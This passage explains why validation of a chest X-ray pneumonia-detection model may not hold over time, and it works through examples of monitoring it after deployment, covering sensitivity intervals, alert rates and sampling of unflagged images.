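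A test result may not hold at a later date, just as it may not hold at another hospital. A hospital may replace a scanner, start treating different patients or change how its radiologists write reports, and last year's test doesn't cover changes made since. Zech and colleagues compared hospitals rather than time periods, so their results can't show how long a validation holds.

Monitoring after deployment is the best available way to address these limits, but it takes time. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a month, 2% of them show pneumonia, and the model detects 80% of those cases. In one month it would detect 16 of 20 cases, which gives a 95% interval for its sensitivity of roughly 56% to 94%. After a year, with 192 of 240 cases detected, the interval would still be about 74% to 85%. A serious decline could therefore continue for months before it was clear from the figures.

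The alert rate gives an earlier signal and needs no labels. If the model normally flags about 11% of X-rays, the monthly figure would usually vary by chance between about 9% and 13%. A jump to 18% would call for an investigation, though it might only mean that more patients were ill. A stable alert rate doesn't prove that the model is safe, because it could miss more pneumonia cases while raising more false alarms.

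Missed cases are the hardest to count because doctors tend to look more closely at the X-rays the model flags. To find more of them, the hospital has to review a random sample of unflagged X-rays. In this example, a sample of 200 would contain only about one missed pneumonia. Monitoring can therefore detect a sudden, large failure fairly quickly, but a small hospital may never see enough cases of a rare disease to detect a gradual failure.
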